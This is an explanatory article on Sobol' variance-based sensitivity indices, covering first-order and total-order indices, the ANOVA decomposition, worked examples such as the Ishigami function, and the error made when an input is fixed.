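# Sobol' indices: first-order and total-order variance shares as a measure of which inputs drive a model's output

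## What question do Sobol' indices answer?

Sobol' indices are numbers between 0 and 1 that divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. An input with an index of 0.6 accounts for 60 per cent of that variance. The indices are used in sensitivity analysis, which *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer* (Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues, 2008) defines as the study of how uncertainty in a model's output can be apportioned to the different sources of uncertainty in its input. They are named after the Russian mathematician Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025), and the apostrophe stands for the soft sign that ends his surname in Cyrillic.

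A model here is any function f that takes inputs X1 to Xd and returns a number Y, such as a formula, a simulation that computes a river's peak height from rainfall and soil properties, or a trained neural network that scores an image. The inputs are uncertain, either because nobody knows their exact values or because the values differ from case to case. An analyst therefore gives each input a probability distribution, and Y varies as the inputs do. *Ilya M. Sobol' (1926–2025)*, a tribute to the mathematician by Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad (2026), gives the question behind his work as how much of the output's uncertainty each uncertain input causes. "Causes" here refers only to effects inside the model. If a simulation gets the river badly wrong, its Sobol' indices still describe the simulation accurately, but they may have little to do with the river.

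### Variance, before and after learning one input

Suppose a commuter's delay Y is the lateness of a train, X1, plus the wait at a level crossing, X2. The train is 0 or 4 minutes late with equal chance, the wait is 0 or 2 minutes with equal chance, and neither affects the other. Y is then 0, 2, 4 or 6 minutes, each with probability one quarter. Its expectation, or mean, is 3, and its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5.

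Now the commuter learns that the train is on time. The delay can only be 0 or 2, so its mean is 1. This mean is the conditional expectation E[Y | X1 = 0]. If the train is 4 minutes late, the conditional expectation is 5. Before the commuter checks the timetable app, E[Y | X1] is itself random. It is 1 or 5 with equal chance, so its variance is 4. The conditional variance is the spread that remains once X1 is known. It is 1 in both cases, because the delay is 0 or 2 when the train is on time and 4 or 6 when it is late.

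The two pieces, 4 and 1, add up to the original 5. This holds for any model whose output has a finite variance:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | Xi]) + E[Var(Y | Xi)]

The first term on the right is the variance that Xi explains, and the second is what remains, on average, after someone learns Xi. Dividing the explained part by the total gives the first-order index:

S_i = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

For the train this is 4/5 = 0.8, and for the level crossing the same steps give 0.2.

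Suppose we run the model many times with random inputs, plot Y against X_i, cut the plot into thin vertical slices and take the mean of Y in each slice. If the slice means vary a lot, X_i matters. For very thin slices, the variance of those means is the numerator of S_i.

Saltelli and colleagues give two reasons to average over all the values Xi might take, instead of fixing it at one typical value and recording the drop in variance. The drop would depend on which value the analyst picked, and for some models fixing an input at a particular value raises the variance. For example, in the model Y = X1 × X2, where X1 is 0 or 2 and X2 is −1 or 1, with all combinations equally likely, the variance of Y is 2. Fixing X1 at 2 raises the variance to 4, and fixing it at 0 reduces the variance to 0. The average of the two is 2, the same as the original variance, so the first-order index of X1 is zero.

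The first-order index of X1 is zero because X1 affects Y only by scaling the effect of X2. This is an interaction, and first-order indices leave interactions out. The total-order index, S_Ti = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(Y), includes them. It is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if every input except Xi were known. For X1 in this example, it is 0.5.

An analyst can also use the first-order index to decide which input to measure first. Suppose each uncertain input has a true value, and finding any one of them takes the same effort. To reduce the output's variance, the best choice is the input with the largest S_i. Saltelli and colleagues call this choice a gamble, because S_i reflects the average reduction in variance over the values the input might have, and the true value could reduce the variance by much less.

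### One point, or the whole range

The more familiar kind of sensitivity is a derivative, which measures how fast Y changes when Xi moves slightly away from a chosen point. In *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, Sobol' (2001) calls this local sensitivity and says it concerns one particular solution. The global approach considers the function over the whole box of possible inputs, and he describes it as a tool for studying the model.

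Derivatives and variance shares can rank inputs differently even in a linear model. Saltelli and colleagues take Y = 2Z1 + 2Z2 + 2Z3 + 2Z4, where the four inputs are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every derivative equals 2, so ranking by derivatives ties all four inputs. But the variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, here 4 + 16 + 36 + 64 = 120, and the four inputs account for about 3, 13, 30 and 53 per cent of it. Scatterplots of Y against each input also clearly show that the inputs are not equally important.

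In a linear model, derivatives can be converted into variance shares. Multiplying each derivative by the standard deviation of its input and dividing by the standard deviation of Y gives a normalised derivative, and its square is exactly that input's share of the variance. A guideline of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change recommends the normalised derivative. However, this conversion depends on the slope being the same everywhere. If Y = X² with X uniform on [−1, 1], the derivative at the midpoint is 0, even though X is the only input and is responsible for all of the variance. An analyst who took the derivative at the midpoint, which is the natural place to take it, would conclude that X does not matter.

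Changing one input at a time from a baseline takes bigger steps but has much the same weakness. With Y = X1 × X2 and a baseline of zero for both, moving either input alone leaves Y at zero. Such designs also cover little of the input space. If the baseline is the centre of a box and each run moves along one axis, the smallest convex region containing all the runs fills at most 1/d! of the box, where d is the number of inputs. That is a sixth for three inputs and less than 1 per cent for five. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) write in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* that analysts in operations research, the study of how best to allocate tasks and resources, mostly work this way and so can miss joint changes that would alter the best plan.

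Derivatives need far fewer runs of the model than global measures do, which is probably part of why most analysts still don't use global measures. Tarantola and colleagues surveyed 16,513 publications on sensitivity analysis and found that global methods made up roughly a fifth. They attributed the slow uptake partly to the complexity of the methods and partly to habit. A local measure is sometimes the right choice, for example when an engineer wants to know how a small adjustment will affect a machine at its present settings.

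### The same formula with different inputs

A global measure averages over an input distribution, so the result depends on which distribution the analyst chose. For example, suppose Y = X1 + X2, where the inputs are independent and uniform on ranges of width w1 and w2. Their variances are w1²/12 and w2²/12, so X1 accounts for a share w1²/(w1² + w2²) of the variance of Y.

| Range of X1 | Range of X2 | Var(Y) | Share of X1 | Share of X2 |
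| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1/12 + 1/12 = 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0, 2] | [0, 1] | 4/12 + 1/12 = 0.417 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| [0, 0.5] | [0, 1] | 0.25/12 + 1/12 = 0.104 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The function is the same in every row, and both derivatives equal 1 throughout. The distribution of X2 is also the same, but its share goes from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.8 because the total variance also depends on X1. **A Sobol' index therefore depends on both the model and the distribution of its inputs.** For example, the Sobol' index of rainfall in a flood model is undefined until someone chooses a rainfall distribution, which could describe a typical year, a century, or the range that an expert thought plausible.

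Choosing the ranges is therefore a large part of the work. Saltelli and colleagues remark that deriving the distributions is in practice the most time-consuming and expensive part of an analysis, especially when it means formally questioning experts, and that the result will be of little help if a range is completely wrong. An input that the analyst holds constant has no variance and gets no index, however much it could affect the output. Their example is a simulation's mesh size, the spacing of its computational grid. A modeller who never varies it may discover too late that it had a dramatic effect on the output.

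Treating a constant as an uncertain input can greatly change the variance shares. In the four-term sum above, the weights were constants and the four Z's accounted for all of the variance. Saltelli and colleagues then made the weights uncertain too, with means of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 and the same standard deviations as the Z's. The formula is the same, but the Z's alone now account for only about 20 per cent of the variance. The other 80 per cent comes from interactions between each weight and the Z that it multiplies.

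Saltelli and colleagues report that in most analyses a few inputs create almost all of the output's uncertainty, so letting more inputs vary often adds little to it. Letting every input vary can still make the output too uncertain to be useful.

### Where the indices came from

The mathematics behind Sobol' indices is older than their name. In 1905 Karl Pearson proposed the correlation ratio, a measure of nonlinear association between two variables, and some later authors used that term for what is now called the first-order index. In 1948 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, working on the theory of estimators, had the idea of splitting a function of independent variables into pieces that involve one variable, two variables and so on. Bradley Efron and Charles Stein developed this idea into a decomposition of variance in 1981.

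Meanwhile, a group of chemists, Robert Cukier and colleagues, had developed another way to calculate variance shares in the early 1970s, the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST). It varies all the inputs at once, each along a wave with its own frequency, and then breaks the output down into frequencies. According to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), an input's first-order index is the proportion of the total variance at the harmonics of that input's frequency. The original FAST gave only first-order indices. It was also hard to program, and few practitioners used it.

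Cukier's work inspired Sobol'. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, published in a Russian journal, Sobol' (1990) defined indices for single inputs and for groups of inputs. The English translation followed in 1993. He later considered the definition more or less evident and the algorithm for estimating the indices the breakthrough. The algorithm uses random sampling and needs only the model's output values, not its formula or derivatives, so it works on any program that will run.

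*Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models* (Homma and Saltelli, 1996) added the total-order index six years after the Russian paper. A model with ten inputs has 1,023 variance shares if each possible interaction is counted separately. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) advises against estimating shares that involve more than two inputs, because of the computing time and because they are hard to interpret. With the total-order index, an analyst can account for every interaction using only two numbers per input, its first-order and total-order indices.

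Engineering and environmental science adopted the indices before machine learning, whose researchers for a long time built their own tools for explaining models. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) argues that interpreting a trained model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that the two fields had developed largely separately. Sobol' died in Moscow on 9 December 2025, aged 99. Sobol' sequences, also named after him, are sets of evenly spread points for numerical integration. They are a separate invention, though analysts often use them to estimate Sobol' indices.

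### What the standard theory assumes

The inputs must be independent, meaning that learning one gives no information about the others. Real inputs often aren't, and Saltelli and colleagues say they assume independence for simplicity. When inputs are correlated, the conditional variances still exist, but the shares no longer add up in the same way.

The output must be a single number. A simulation that returns a map or a time series needs a separate analysis for each value of interest, or a summary such as the maximum. The output's variance must also be finite and greater than zero. Most models meet this condition, but Y = 1/X with X uniform on [0, 1] does not, because values of X near zero make Y so large that its variance is infinite and can't be divided into shares.

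Sobol' states the theory for inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, but it also applies to independent inputs with other distributions. Each such input can be written as a function of a uniform one, and that function then becomes part of the model.

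## How is a model's variance divided into main effects and interactions?

When the inputs are independent, any model whose output has a finite variance is the sum of a constant, functions of one input, functions of two inputs and so on, up to a function of all the inputs. This sum is called the functional ANOVA decomposition. ANOVA, or analysis of variance, goes back to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie and divides the variance of experimental results among the factors the experimenter varied. The pieces of the decomposition are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. A Sobol' index is the variance of one piece, or of several, divided by the variance of the output.

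### Building the terms

In the commuter example, the train is 0 or 4 minutes late and the wait at the level crossing is 0 or 2 minutes. Suppose that when both delays occur, the commuter also misses a connection and arrives 10 minutes late instead of 6. The four combinations of delays are still equally likely.

| Train | Crossing | Delay Y | Constant f_0 | Train f_1 | Crossing f_2 | Interaction f_12 |
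| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on time | open | 0 | 4 | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| on time | closed | 2 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| late | open | 4 | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| late | closed | 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The constant f_0 is the mean delay, 4 minutes. The main effect of an input is the conditional mean of Y given that input, minus the overall mean:

f_i = E[Y | X_i] − f_0

The mean delay is 1 minute when the train is on time and 7 when it is late, so f_1 is −3 or 3. For the crossing the conditional means are 2 and 6, so f_2 is −2 or 2. The interaction is whatever remains after subtracting the constant and both main effects:

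f_ij = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_0 − f_i − f_j

The missed connection changes the mean and both main effects as well as the interaction. Without it, the mean was 3, the main effects were ±2 and ±1, and there was no interaction. The four extra minutes it adds on the worst mornings raise the mean by 1, enlarge each main effect by 1, and leave an interaction of ±1. Main effects therefore include part of an effect that occurs only when inputs combine.

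The same rule works for any set of inputs. Write u for the set and X_u for the inputs in it. Then

f_u = E[Y | X_u] − (the sum of f_v over every smaller set v inside u, including the empty set)

where the term for the empty set is f_0. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, describes the step as subtracting the sub-effects from f and averaging the residual over the inputs outside u. Moving the sum to the other side gives an equation that does much of the work below:

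E[Y | X_u] = the sum of f_v over every set v inside u, including u itself

If u contains all the inputs, E[Y | X_u] is Y, so the terms add up exactly to the model's output, however irregular the model is.

### Why the terms are uncorrelated

*Worst-Case Completion of Tensors with Approximately Few ANOVA Terms* (Foucart and Shao, 2026) gives a short proof that uses only averaging. P_j denotes averaging a function over X_j while the other inputs stay fixed. Averaging twice over the same input has the same effect as averaging once, and the order of averaging over different inputs does not matter.

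Any function is the sum of its average over X_j and the rest: f = P_j f + (1 − P_j) f. Splitting f in this way for X1, and then splitting both pieces for X2, gives four pieces:

f = P_1 P_2 f + (1 − P_1) P_2 f + P_1 (1 − P_2) f + (1 − P_1)(1 − P_2) f

With two inputs, P_1 P_2 f is the mean f_0. The piece (1 − P_1) P_2 f equals E[Y | X1] − f_0, which is f_1. Similarly, the other two pieces are f_2 and f_12. With d inputs there are 2^d pieces, one for each subset u of the inputs. The piece for u comes from applying 1 − P_j for every input j in u and P_j for every input j outside it.

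**Every term f_u averages to zero over each of its own inputs, whatever values the other inputs take.** Averaging over input j applies P_j to an expression that already contains the factor 1 − P_j, and P_j(1 − P_j) = P_j − P_j = 0. In the commuter's table, f_12 is 1 and −1 on the two mornings with a punctual train, and −1 and 1 on the two with a late one, so each pair averages to zero.

Any two different sets u and v differ in at least one input, say X_j, which is in u but not in v. We can find the mean of the product f_u × f_v by averaging over X_j first. Since f_v does not depend on X_j, it is a constant factor in this average, and f_u averages to zero over X_j. The product therefore has mean zero, which is what it means for f_u and f_v to be orthogonal. Because every term except the constant has mean zero, orthogonal terms are also uncorrelated.

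The proof uses independence twice: it computes E[Y | X_u] by averaging over each input outside u separately, and it averages over X_j using the same distribution whatever values the other inputs take. Neither step is valid if X_j tends to be high when another input is high. In the extreme case, Y = X1 + X2 and the two inputs have mean zero and are always equal. The recursion then gives f_1 = 2X1, f_2 = 2X2 and f_12 = −(X1 + X2). These terms still sum to Y, but each has the same variance as Y, so their variances sum to three times the variance of Y.

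The zero-average property also makes the decomposition unique. If any set of terms adds up to f and has this property, averaging over every input outside u removes each term that involves one of those inputs, and the remaining terms add up to E[Y | X_u]. Starting from the empty set, this determines each term in turn, and the terms are the same ones the recursion gives. Sobol' defines the decomposition by the zero averages and derives the terms from them.

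Sobol' had reached the decomposition by another route in 1969. According to Owen, Hoeffding decomposed the function by averaging, while Sobol' expanded it in a standard set of step functions, called Haar functions, and then grouped the ones that involve the same inputs. Foucart and Shao do something similar for a function on a grid. They take its Fourier transform, which writes it as a sum of waves, and the term for u consists of the waves that vary along every input in u and along no other. For terms that involve many inputs, this takes far less computation than the recursion.

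Other operations besides averaging can split a function into 2^d terms. Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, give a general formula in which other operations can replace P_j, provided that they remove the dependence on X_j and can be applied in any order. For example, setting X_j to a fixed reference value gives the "anchored" decomposition. Its terms also add up to f, and they take less computation because they need no averages, but they are generally correlated, so their variances do not add up to the variance of Y.

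### From terms to indices

Since Y − f_0 is the sum of all the other terms, squaring it gives the square of each term plus the products of different terms. Taking the mean removes the products, because the terms are orthogonal. What is left is the variance identity:

Var(Y) = the sum of V_u over every non-empty set u, where V_u = Var(f_u)

For the commuter, V_1 = 9, V_2 = 4 and V_12 = 1, which add up to 14. Calculating the variance directly, as the average of the squared distances from the mean (16, 4, 0 and 36), also gives 56/4 = 14.

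The index of a term is its share of the variance, S_u = V_u / Var(Y), and these shares add up to 1. For a single input, f_i differs from E[Y | X_i] only by a constant, so S_i is the first-order index, Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y). For a pair, the second-order index S_ij measures only the interaction. The commuter's shares are 9/14 = 0.64 for the train, 4/14 = 0.29 for the crossing and 1/14 = 0.07 for the interaction.

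The closed index of a group of inputs u is the share of variance the group explains together, Var(E[Y | X_u]) / Var(Y). It has the same form as the first-order index. Because E[Y | X_u] is the sum of the terms inside u, and those terms are uncorrelated, the closed index is the sum of their shares. For the pair X1 and X2 it is S_1 + S_2 + S_12. Hoyt and Owen (2020) use the name "closed index" in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, and in an earlier paper Owen calls the same quantity, before dividing by Var(Y), the "lower index".

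The variance of the term for a set of inputs u is the closed variance of u minus the *term* variances V_v of all the smaller sets v inside it. Subtracting the closed variances of the smaller sets instead gives the right answer for pairs, because the closed variance of a single input equals its term variance, but for three or more inputs it subtracts some terms several times. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) subtracts closed variances in its general formula, although its recursion for the terms themselves is correct.

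The error is easy to see for Y = X1 + X2 + X3, where the inputs are independent and each has variance 1. There are no interactions, so V_123 should be 0. The closed variance of all three inputs is 3, and subtracting the three main-effect variances leaves 0. But each pair has a closed variance of 2, so subtracting the closed variances of all the single inputs and pairs gives 3 − 3 − 6 = −6, which can't be a variance. Owen gives a correct formula in terms of closed variances, with alternating signs. It subtracts those of the pairs and adds back those of the single inputs, which here gives 3 − 6 + 3 = 0.

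### The total-order index

Write X_~i for all the inputs except X_i. The total-order index, E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y), is also the sum of the shares of every term that involves X_i:

S_Ti = the sum of S_u over every set u that contains i

To see that the two forms are equal, split the variance of Y according to what the other inputs explain, in the same way as for a single input:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_~i]) + E[Var(Y | X_~i)]

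The conditional mean E[Y | X_~i] is the sum of all the terms that do not involve X_i, so its variance is the sum of their variances. By the variance identity, the rest of Var(Y), which is E[Var(Y | X_~i)], is the sum of the variances of the terms that do involve X_i. Dividing by Var(Y) shows that S_Ti is the sum of those terms' variance shares. S_Ti is also 1 minus the closed index of all the other inputs.

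If the crossing is open, the commuter's train is delayed by 0 or 4, with variance 4. If it is closed, the delay is 2 or 10, with variance 16. The average of these variances is 10 and the total variance is 14, so the first input's total-order index is 10/14 = 0.71. Adding the shares of f_1 and f_12 gives the same result, (9 + 1)/14.

The first-order index S_i is never larger than S_Ti, because S_Ti is the sum of S_i and the shares of the interactions involving X_i, which can't be negative. The two are equal exactly when X_i takes part in no interaction. If S_Ti is 0, every term involving X_i has zero variance, so the output does not depend on X_i, except perhaps on a set of input values with probability zero.

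### Why analysts usually report two numbers per input

A model with d inputs has 2^d − 1 variance shares, one for each non-empty set of inputs. That is 7 shares for three inputs and more than a million for twenty. Hoyt and Owen study a neural network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, and its number of shares has 237 digits. The same network has 1,568 first-order and total-order indices, two for each input. Both kinds of index are ratios of conditional variances, so they can be computed without working out the individual terms.

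With two or three inputs, the first-order and total-order indices determine every interaction's share of the variance. For three, 1 − S_T3 is the closed index of X1 and X2, which equals S_1 + S_2 + S_12, so S_12 = 1 − S_T3 − S_1 − S_2. The other interactions follow in the same way. With four or more inputs, models with different interactions can have the same first-order and total-order indices. For example, if every input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, X1X2 + X3X4 and X1X3 + X2X4 both have a first-order index of 0 and a total-order index of 0.5 for every input.

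Most of the shares may be tiny. Sobol' gives the example of a product of eight factors, (|4X_i − 2| + a_i)/(1 + a_i), with each X_i uniform on [0, 1]. The constant a_i is 0 for two of the inputs and 3 for the other six, and a larger constant makes a factor vary less. Every factor has mean 1, so we can write it as 1 + h_i, where h_i has mean zero. Multiplying out the eight factors gives the decomposition, in which f_1 is h_1, f_12 is h_1 h_2, and so on. The variance of each term is the product of the variances of its h's, which are 1/3 when a_i = 0 and 1/48 when a_i = 3.

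The first-order indices are 0.329 for each strong input and 0.021 for each weak one, and the interaction of the two strong inputs has a share of 0.110. The 8 main effects and 28 pair interactions account for 98 per cent of the variance, although there are 255 shares in all. Sobol' also shows that if a model is approximated by its low-order terms only, the mean squared error divided by the variance of Y equals the sum of the omitted shares. Keeping only the main effects and pair interactions of this product therefore gives an error of about 2 per cent of the variance.

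### The Ishigami function in full

Ishigami and Homma introduced a function in 1990 that has since become a standard test for sensitivity analysis, because its indices have exact values and one of its inputs has an unusual effect:

Y = sin X1 + 7 sin² X2 + 0.1 X3⁴ sin X1

The three inputs are independent and uniform on [−π, π]. The calculation needs only a few means and variances, where X is any one of the inputs. The mean of sin X is 0. The mean of sin² X is 1/2, and its variance is 1/8. The mean of X⁴ is π⁴/5, and its variance is π⁸/9 − π⁸/25 = 16π⁸/225.

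Both terms with sin X1 average to zero, so the constant is f_0 = 7/2 = 3.5. Given X1, the average of 0.1 X3⁴ is π⁴/50, or about 1.95, so E[Y | X1] = 3.5 + (1 + π⁴/50) sin X1. The main effect of X1 is almost three times as large as the sin X1 term alone, because the third term adds to it on average. Given X2, everything except 7 sin² X2 averages to zero. Given X3, sin X1 still averages to zero, so E[Y | X3] is 3.5 for every value of X3, and X3 has no main effect.

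The conditional mean E[Y | X1, X2] is (1 + π⁴/50) sin X1 + 7 sin² X2, which equals f_0 + f_1 + f_2, so f_12 is zero. E[Y | X2, X3] is 7 sin² X2, and f_23 is also zero. Subtracting f_0 and f_1 from E[Y | X1, X3] leaves f_13 = (0.1 X3⁴ − π⁴/50) sin X1. The terms found so far add up to Y, so f_123 is zero.

| Term | Formula | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f_1 | (1 + π⁴/50) sin X1 | (1 + π⁴/50)²/2 = 4.346 | 0.314 |
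| f_2 | 7 sin² X2 − 3.5 | 49/8 = 6.125 | 0.442 |
| f_13 | (0.1 X3⁴ − π⁴/50) sin X1 | 8π⁸/22,500 = 3.374 | 0.244 |
| f_3, f_12, f_23, f_123 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All terms | Y − 3.5 | 13.845 | 1 |

The variance of f_13 is the variance of 0.1 X3⁴, which is 0.01 × 16π⁸/225, multiplied by the mean of sin² X1, which is 1/2. Each input's total-order index is the sum of all the variance shares that involve that input.

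| Input | First-order index | Total-order index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 0.314 | 0.314 + 0.244 = 0.558 |
| X2 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| X3 | 0 | 0.244 |

*Create a polynomial chaos for the Ishigami function*, a documentation page for the uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, lists the same values to more decimal places. We can check the total-order index of X3 with the index's other form, which averages the variance X3 causes when X1 and X2 are fixed and divides it by the total variance. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Computer Models with joint metamodels* (2008), which treats X3 as an uncontrollable input, gives that variance as π⁸(1/900 − 1/2500) sin² X1. The mean of sin² X1 is 1/2, so the average is 3.374, and dividing by 13.845 gives 0.244 again.

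Anyone using the Ishigami function to test software should check its last coefficient. UQTestFuns' *Ishigami Function*, a page of reference results, lists versions with 0.1 and 0.05, and the variance it tabulates, 8.917, is for the 0.05 version. Halving the coefficient also reverses the ranking of X1 and X2, as the total-order index of X1 falls from 0.558 to 0.313 and that of X2 rises from 0.442 to 0.687.

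The main effect of X3 is zero because of the range of X1 as well as the formula. Since sin X1 is positive as often as it is negative, increasing X3⁴ raises Y in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half. If X1 is uniform on [0, π] instead, sin X1 is never negative and has a mean of 2/π. With the same formula and the same distribution of X3, X3 now has a main effect with a share of 0.265, and the share of its interaction with X1 falls from 0.244 to 0.062. The total variance involving X3 is still 3.374, because sin² X1 has a mean of 1/2 on both ranges, but most of it now counts as a main effect.

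## How should the two indices be read when inputs interact?

First-order indices help an analyst decide which input to measure more precisely, and total-order indices help decide which inputs to hold constant. When a model has no interactions, the two indices are equal, so one ranking serves both decisions. When inputs interact, the rankings can differ, and an input that is not worth measuring on its own may still affect the output too much, through its interactions, to be held constant.

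### Measuring an input

S_i measures the average fall in variance from learning an input, as a share of the total variance, so an analyst who uses it to decide what to measure may see a larger or smaller fall. For the commuter who can miss a connection, the train's first-order index is 9/14 because learning whether the train is on time reduces the variance of the delay from 14 to 5 on average. The variance falls to 1 if the train is on time and only to 9 if it is late.

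Saltelli and colleagues call this use of the index factor prioritisation, "factor" being their word for an input. It makes most sense for inputs whose true value someone could find out, such as the activation energy of a chemical reaction. No experiment done beforehand will settle the wind direction at a given place and time, so a large S_i for wind direction still describes where the variance comes from but doesn't identify a useful measurement.

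First-order indices can also mislead an analyst who can measure several inputs. Suppose Y = X1X2 + X3/2, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal chance. The variance is 1.25, S_3 is 0.2, and S_1 and S_2 are both 0. If the analyst can measure only one input, the best choice is X3. If the analyst can measure two, the best choice is X1 and X2, because measuring both removes 80 per cent of the variance, while measuring any pair that includes X3 removes only 20 per cent. The analyst needs the closed indices of the pairs to see this. Saltelli and colleagues describe a related task, variance cutting, which aims to bring the variance below a set tolerance by fixing as few inputs as possible.

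### Fixing an input

When S_Ti is close to zero, little variance would remain if every input except X_i were known, so the analyst can set X_i to a constant. This step, called factor fixing, simplifies the model. Saltelli and colleagues think that in policy disputes it also guards against the charge that one side is hiding behind an overly complex model.

To see how much error fixing an input X_i causes, suppose we draw all the inputs at random and run the model to get Y. We then replace X_i with an independent draw from its distribution, keep the other inputs, and run the model again to get Y′. This second output is what a simplified model would give with X_i fixed at the new value.

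For any given values of the other inputs, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the same distribution, whose variance is Var(Y | X_~i). Their difference has mean zero and twice that variance. Averaging over the other inputs gives

E[(Y − Y′)²] = 2 E[Var(Y | X_~i)] = 2 S_Ti Var(Y)

Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*, prove this for groups of inputs as well as single ones, and show that no choice of constant brings the error below S_Ti Var(Y). The simplified model depends only on the other inputs, and the function of those inputs with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional mean E[Y | X_~i], whose error is exactly S_Ti Var(Y). *An approximation theoretic perspective of the Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) characterises the total-order index as the error of approximating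 the model without X_i. Fixing X_i at a randomly chosen constant doubles the expected error because it replaces the average over X_i with the model's output at a single value of X_i.

The commuter example shows the doubling. The four delays are 0, 2, 4 and 10 minutes, and the crossing's total-order index is 5/14. If the commuter assumes the crossing is always open, the predicted delays are 0, 0, 4 and 4, and the squared errors are 0, 4, 0 and 36, with a mean of 10. Assuming the crossing is always closed also gives a mean of 10. Predicting the average delay for each state of the train, 1 minute or 7, gives a mean squared error of 5, half as large.

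Always predicting the overall mean gives a mean squared error equal to Var(Y). So if S_Ti is above 0.5, fixing X_i at a random value is on average worse than replacing the model with its mean.

The error can depend heavily on the value at which an input is fixed. Sobol' and colleagues test a product of eight factors like the one in the previous section, with different constants. The fourth input has a total-order index of 0.010, and fixing it at a random value gives an average error of 0.020 of the variance. By their formula, fixing it at 0.25 or 0.75 gives an error of only 0.010, but fixing it at 0, 0.5 or 1 gives about 0.042. The middle of the range, which looks like the natural default, is therefore one of the worst choices. They also show that fixing an input at a random value gives an error below three times its total-order index with a probability of at least one half.

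*Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing* (2022) reports tests on a 21-input function of the same family. Fixing inputs sometimes caused large errors even when the preliminary analysis had suggested it was safe, and the number of inputs that could safely be fixed depended on the default values.

An analyst can use the 2 S_Ti formula to decide how small an index must be before fixing inputs. An analyst who will accept a mean squared error of 1 per cent of the variance, and has no reason to prefer one constant over another, should fix only a group of inputs whose joint total-order index is at most 0.005. The sum of the individual total-order indices is an upper limit for the group's index, because it counts any interaction between two members twice. In the eight-factor test, fixing the five weakest inputs together produces an average error of 0.022, hardly more than fixing the fourth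 input alone.

### Three small models

Let Y = X1X2, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal chance. A staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs works like this. Flipping either switch always changes the light, but knowing the position of only one doesn't help you guess whether the light is on. Whatever X1 is, Y is −1 or 1 with equal chance, so E[Y | X1] is always 0 and S_1 = 0. If we know X2 but not X1, Y still has its full variance of 1, so S_T1 = 1. By symmetry, S_2 = 0 and S_T2 = 1.

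Suppose an analyst sees S_1 = 0 and fixes X1 at 1. The model becomes Y = X2, whose variance is still 1, so checking the output's variance doesn't reveal the error. But half of the outputs now have the wrong sign. Each of these has a squared error of 4, so the mean squared error is 2, which matches the formula.

Let Y = X² with X uniform on [−1, 1]. The covariance of X and Y is E[X³] = 0, so their correlation is 0 and the best-fitting straight line is flat. But X determines Y completely, so S = S_T = 1. Correlation measures only a linear trend, while the first-order index captures any change in the mean of Y as X varies, so curvature alone never makes S_i small.

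If Y is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, the inputs do not interact, and S_i = S_Ti for every input. This holds even when the functions are nonlinear, as in a sum of squares.

### The gap and the sums

The gap S_Ti − S_i is the share of variance due to all interactions that involve X_i. It is 0.07 for each input in the commuter example, 0 for each input in the sum and 1 for each input in the product.

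When the gaps between first-order and total-order indices are small, *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) advises estimating each input's relative contribution by dividing its first-order index by the sum of the first-order indices. This is unsafe when the gaps are large. In Saltelli and colleagues' sum of four Z's with uncertain weights, the first-order indices add up to only 0.20, all of it from the Z's. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would make the weights appear to have no effect, although the fourth weight has a total-order index of 0.578.

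All the variance shares add up to 1, so the first-order indices, which leave out interactions, add up to at most 1. The shortfall is the share of all interactions. Total-order indices add up to at least 1 because each interaction is counted once for every input involved. An interaction of three inputs, for example, enters the sum three times (*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, 2026). Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, combine the two bounds into one inequality, in which both sums equal 1 if the model is additive.

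| Model | First-order indices | Sum | Total-order indices | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1 + X2, inputs −1 or 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| X1X2, inputs 0 or 2 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33 |
| X1X2, inputs −1 or 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Ishigami function | 0.314, 0.442, 0 | 0.756 | 0.558, 0.442, 0.244 | 1.244 |

Total-order indices add up to more than 1 when inputs interact, so they should not be shown in a pie chart. Shapley effects split each interaction equally among its inputs, so they lie between the first-order and total-order indices and add up to 1.

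*Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) argues that a model with many inputs can't have many influential ones because the shares add up to 1, so 100 equally influential inputs could each contribute only 1 per cent. This is right for first-order indices but wrong for total-order indices: in a product of 100 inputs that are each −1 or 1, every input has a total-order index of 1, and changing any one of them reverses the sign of the output. Models with only a few influential inputs may well be common, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it.

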